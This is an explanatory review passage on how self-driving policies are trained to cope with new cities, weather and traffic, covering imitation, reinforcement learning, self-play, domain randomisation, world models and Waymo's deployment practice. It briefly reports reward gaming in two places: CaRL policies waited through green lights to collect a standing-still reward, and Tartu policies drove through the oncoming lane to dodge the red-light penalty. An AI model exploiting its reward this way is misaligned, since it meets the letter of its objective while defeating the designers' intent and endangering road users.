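Some newer systems work out a fallback for the particular scene. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one that calculates which states a vehicle could reach in the next few moments. If any are unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over. This can guarantee safety over a short period, but only if the calculation uses the right physics, including the weaker grip of a wet road.

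Another system, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to suggest where a vehicle could go and what it should avoid, then plans a path there. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) compares FORTRESS in CARLA with AESOP, which identifies unusual situations and selects a response. AESOP's original planner plans a path to a destination chosen in advance, without checking whether the path is safe. FORTRESS does check, but it accepts any plan that isn't close to a known kind of failure, so it could miss a danger that nobody has described to it.

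A perfect novelty detector would flag every street in a new town, so a car that stopped each time could not drive there. To be useful there, a planner would need to identify which differences affect safety and still drive well when it encounters one.

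## Which changes to data and training reduce unsafe extrapolation?

A log of competent driving does not record what happens after a bad decision, how other drivers would have reacted to a different choice, or what roads and weather are like elsewhere. Developers can add each of these to training, and the table lists the kind of shift each addition mainly addresses.

| Missing from the log | What developers can add | Shift |
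|---|---|---|
| Results of bad decisions | Practice in simulation, with a reward | Action shift, covariate shift |
| Other drivers' reactions | Simulated traffic that responds | Action shift, covariate shift |
| Other roads, weather and customs | More places, randomised simulation, local maps, pretrained models | Scene shift |

Training in simulation has clearly reduced collisions in familiar kinds of scenes. For new places, the largest measured gain comes from training a policy on a map of the city where it will drive. There is much less evidence about new weather.

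### Adding consequences

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes BC-SAC, a Waymo method that trains a policy on the results of its own mistakes. It combines behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm. In log playback, the policy takes over the car in a ten-second scene recorded in San Francisco. If it pulls out too early, it hits a car that the human driver avoided, and the critic learns from the collision.

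The policy is trained to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]+H(\pi)$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is for cloning and is computed on more than 100,000 miles of human driving ($\mathcal{D}$). The second favours actions with a high Q-value, and the third, the entropy $H$, rewards some randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. TD3+BC uses similar terms, but BC-SAC can try an action and correct that action's Q-value, so it is not offline reinforcement learning.

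The reward penalises the car when it is less than one metre from the nearest vehicle. The penalty is the shortfall in metres, so a car that passes 0.4 metres from a parked van gets −0.6. A similar penalty starts one metre from the edge of the road. The reward does not cover comfort, traffic rules or progress, so the policy has to learn these from the human driving.

Lu and colleagues also selected training scenes by difficulty. They trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a scene, then used it to rank four million scenes. All the policies in the table trained on the hardest 10 per cent. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver's.

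| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress, all scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 ± 0.82 | 3.64 ± 0.31 | 98 |
| MGAIL (imitation with practice in simulation) | 4.21 ± 0.95 | 2.45 ± 0.35 | 97 |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33 ± 0.47 | 5.60 ± 0.86 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 ± 0.31 | 2.81 ± 0.26 | 88 |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL, the best imitation method. MGAIL also trains in simulation, but it learns to match the situations and actions in the human data and uses no reward. It achieved about half of BC-SAC's improvement over cloning, so training in simulation may have mattered about as much as the reward.

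The choice of training scenes also had a large effect. When Lu and colleagues trained the cloned policy on all scenes, it failed in 9.74 per cent of the hardest tests. Training it on only the hardest 10 per cent of scenes cut that failure rate by 41 per cent, without a reward or simulator.

Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered 12 per cent less distance than the human drivers. Its reward does not favour faster driving, and adding a small reward for progress made it drive considerably further without many more failures.

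Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each of BC-SAC and MGAIL. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the MGAIL failures, a replayed car ran into the policy's car after the policy's car had deviated from the recording. Real drivers might have braked in some of those cases. But BC-SAC also caused seven collisions by moving into another lane, while MGAIL caused none that way in this sample.

BC-SAC therefore reduces failures from action shift and covariate shift, at least in log playback. The experiments didn't test scene shift, because the training and test scenes all came from San Francisco. A hard scene isn't necessarily unfamiliar, since a dense merge in San Francisco may be well represented in the data. An empty street in Singapore would be unfamiliar to a policy trained on that data, even though it may be easy for anyone who knows to keep left.

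### Practice with camera images

BC-SAC's policy receives a map and the positions of other road users. A policy that drives from camera images also needs new images whenever it leaves the recorded path. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produced these with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as many small coloured blobs and can quickly render it from a new position.

The policy was first trained by imitation on 2,000 hours of human driving. It was then trained further in 3,968 reconstructed scenes with dense, risky traffic, where it was penalised for collisions and for straying too far from the human driver's path. The table shows results from 337 other reconstructed scenes.

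| Last stage of training | Collisions (% of scenes) | Average distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9 | 0.238 |
| Reward only | 14.3 | 0.345 |
| Four reward steps per imitation step | 8.9 | 0.257 |
| Eight reward steps per imitation step | 12.5 | 0.323 |

The best mixture had 30 collisions, compared with 77 for imitation alone. VADv2, an imitation planner trained on the same human driving, had 91. Gao and colleagues chose the mixture using the same scenes as the final comparison, so its lead may be somewhat smaller on new scenes.

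The penalties alone were not enough. Gao and colleagues also used extra training objectives that showed the policy which way to correct a mistake, such as slowing down to avoid a collision ahead or steering right when an obstacle is on the left. Without these objectives, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, slightly worse than with imitation only.

A drive ended as soon as the car crashed or strayed too far, because the rendered images then became unreliable. RAD can therefore teach recovery only from small errors. Other road users repeated their recorded motion, and the rendering was weak for pedestrians and in low light. The test scenes also came from the same collection as the training scenes, so RAD was not tested in a new city.

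### Traffic that responds

In log playback, other cars never brake or make room for the car driven by the learned policy. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation, with 300 million steps in CARLA and a separate run of 500 million in nuPlan. The policy received exact positions and a map.

Their reward for each step is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

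$\text{RC}_t$ is the share of the route completed in that step. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for faults such as speeding. Any serious fault ends the drive, so the policy loses the reward for the rest of the route. $T$ is an additional penalty for collisions and running red lights. The total reward is limited because the route can only be completed once. An earlier reward function gave the policy reward for standing still at red lights, and some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

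The table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan's validation scenarios.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |

The imitation planner lost 6.9 points when the other cars began to respond to it, while CaRL lost 0.7. ICDP, the offline method that accounts for other drivers, scored 84.3 in reactive traffic. These results suggest a policy can learn aspects of interaction through practice that are hard to learn from a log. But the reactive cars follow a simple formula, and planning with hand-written rules still worked slightly better.

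In CARLA, CaRL scored 64, only slightly above the 62 scored by a planner that imitated a rule-based driver and below the 73 scored by that driver itself. Jaeger and colleagues allowed training in the test towns and have not tested CaRL in new towns or on a real car.

### Randomising the simulation

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy in many random versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will be close to one of them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied it on a very large scale in Gigaflow, a simulator in which a single policy controls every road user.

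Gigaflow has only eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road, but it randomly stretches, skews and mirrors them. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. The simulator also varies the vehicles, adds noise and gives each driver different reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days of training.

The Gigaflow policy then beat the best earlier planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of those benchmarks. The nuPlan and Waymax results are good evidence that a policy can transfer to new road layouts, because those benchmarks use maps of real streets in several cities, including Singapore. The CARLA result is weaker evidence, since Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's.

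In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In Gigaflow's own simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. But the other cars there used the same policy, so this figure does not predict how often it would crash on real roads.

*TerraZero* attributes Gigaflow's robustness to self-play combined with randomisation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives more direct evidence that randomisation helps. Its policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with random errors of up to 10 per cent in how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands. Policies trained without these errors made no real progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The better policy trained with them completed 84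 per cent of its route on one set of tests.

Even so, it scored 29 out of 100 overall on those tests, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The Tartu policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained much less. They sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns, perhaps because Tartu's map had few such turns. They also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

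The Tartu simulator also varied tyre grip, with a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. Within that range, a car travelling at 15 m/s would need between 9 and 16 metres to stop. On packed snow, where the coefficient may be about 0.25, it would need about 46 metres. Randomisation prepares a policy only for conditions within the chosen range, so whoever sets the range has to know in advance what the new place might be like.

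It is also unclear which changes matter most. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car in mixed simulated traffic. Self-play alone averaged 93.1 across six tests, compared with 92.2 to 92.4 when combined with perturbations, data augmentation or both.

### Practising on the new city's map

Randomisation prepares a policy for many possible places, but a company usually knows which city it will enter next. Wang and colleagues, whose Boston policy reached its goal in only 42 per cent of tests in Singapore, used this knowledge in a method called NOMAD. It needs a map of the new city, its speed limits and an estimate of traffic density, but no recordings of anyone driving there.

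NOMAD places cars at random on the Singapore map and gives each a destination. Every car uses a copy of the Boston policy, which receives a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from dropping actions that were likely under the original Boston policy. The policy can therefore keep general habits, such as smooth braking, while learning to use the correct side of the road.

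After a billion steps of practice, its success rate in Singapore was between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which version the researchers selected. In one comparison, off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent and collisions from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, total failures fell from 63.3 to 13.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on recordings from 3,200 Singapore scenes in addition to practice on the map. It did only slightly better than NOMAD, so a map and a simulator replaced most of what local recordings would have provided about road layout and traffic direction.

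NOMAD familiarizes a policy with one new city before the car arrives, but it doesn't make the policy better at handling unfamiliar cities in general. The tests also gave the policy exact positions, simplified how cars move, and filled the road with copies of the same policy. Real drivers in Singapore might be less predictable than those copies. The map left out some features, including roadside parking.

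### Local customs

A map shows which way traffic flows but not how drivers negotiate a merge. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn conventions that work among copies of itself but confuse people. In extreme cases, it might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

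To remedy this, they clone a policy from a small amount of human driving, then penalise the self-play policy for departing from it. The table shows results in scenes where other road users replayed human motion.

| Training | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play plus 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
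| Self-play plus 3 hours of human driving | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |

Training with half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the vehicles left the road more often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. An imitation model trained on all 52 days of driving in Waymo's dataset had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent.

A company might therefore need only a short recording from a new city to teach a policy the local driving customs. The study does not test this, because its human driving data and test scenes came from the same dataset. Testing against replayed drivers also cannot show whether real people would find the policy's behaviour confusing.

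### Unfamiliar images

All the self-play policies described here receive object positions, so they don't have to recognise an unfamiliar street from images. Developers can prepare a camera policy for this task by changing the colours or brightness of training images (image augmentation), or by starting from a network already trained on a wide range of other images.

The measured benefits in unfamiliar scenes are mixed. Learning to label roads and vehicles helped World on Rails a lot in a new town and new weather, but a method designed to ignore changes in appearance helped only slightly in simulated heavy rain. Codevilla and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary photographs mainly made results on empty roads less variable.

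Large models trained on images and text may help with events that are rare in driving logs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini can recognise the danger and prompt the car to take another route. Waymo doesn't report how much this improves driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning. A separate, faster system therefore controls the car.

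Wang and colleagues also mention a method that uses language models to read local traffic laws and correct plans that break them, but they note that these laws do not describe how to take a particular bend smoothly. They report that large models from the British developer Wayve can drive in new cities similar to those in their training data. Cities with very different traffic still require local demonstrations.

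### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, so a policy can train in its simulated scenes. This could expose the policy to the consequences of its actions and to more varied situations, but the policy also learns from the model's wrong predictions as if they were correct.

The results so far do not show a clear advantage for world models. When Jaeger and colleagues reproduced Think2Drive, a planner trained in a world model, it scored 7 on the CARLA test where CaRL scored 64. This comparison does not show that world models are a bad idea, because they reproduced Think2Drive from its published description and CaRL used far more simulated driving.

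Newer world models also learn from non-driving data. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied set of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text instruction. Waymo has used it to simulate snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant. According to Waymo, its simulations also stay realistic when the car takes a very different route from the recorded one, while reconstructed scenes like RAD's often do not.

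Such a model may greatly reduce the problem of unfamiliar images, but its simulated braking on snow may still be unrealistic, because video gives only indirect information about how well the tyres grip. Wang and colleagues also warn that world models may generate inaccurate scenarios for cities they have not seen. Waymo has shown examples of its model's output, but no figures for how much driving on real roads improves after practice in it.

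### What developers of deployed cars do

Waymo combines most of these remedies. It trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation and also on recordings of its cars driving on public roads. An evaluation system called the Critic (not a Q-function) searches the recordings for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the new version of the model in simulation before releasing it.

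This resembles DAgger, except that software supplies the corrections instead of an expert. Waymo says its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than its human drivers recorded. Its logs therefore show the situations its own software gets into, so training on them protects against covariate shift better than training on recordings of human driving alone.

Waymo considers replaying logs insufficient and uses simulated traffic that reacts to the car, but it says no amount of simulation can replace driving without a human at the wheel. A separate system checks each planned path before the car follows it.

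The truck developer PlusAI (2026) describes a similar combination. It uses data from real driving, and self-play to rehearse difficult negotiations with other drivers. Its planner proposes several paths, and a safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. Neither company has published an experiment that separates the effects of logs, simulation and rewards.

### Entering new cities and snow

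Before offering rides in a new city, Waymo makes a detailed map and drives there, rather than relying on its policy to handle the city without preparation. The cars use the map alongside their sensors. Waymo's cars arrived in Philadelphia in the summer of 2025 and by December were driving autonomously with a person at the wheel, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). When Waymo (2026) announced its return to Boston, it said it was still adapting to the city's cobblestones, narrow alleys and roundabouts.

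Snow requires separate preparation because a map does not show how slippery a road is today. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reported driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles in total. The company supplemented this limited snow experience with tests on closed courses, where cars could lose traction on ice without endangering anyone, and simulations of rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

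Waymo says its system can distinguish snow, slush and ice, and that it reduces speed and brakes differently when it detects less grip. This addresses the problem of a policy receiving the same inputs on dry and slippery roads. Waymo gives no failure rates in snow, so we can't tell how well the system works.

Waymo also limits where and when its cars operate. In March 2026, after a winter of testing in several snowy cities, the company said it monitors conditions in real time and adjusts its operations to match, the Denver newspaper Westword reported. If conditions differ too much from those it has tested, it can keep the cars off the road.
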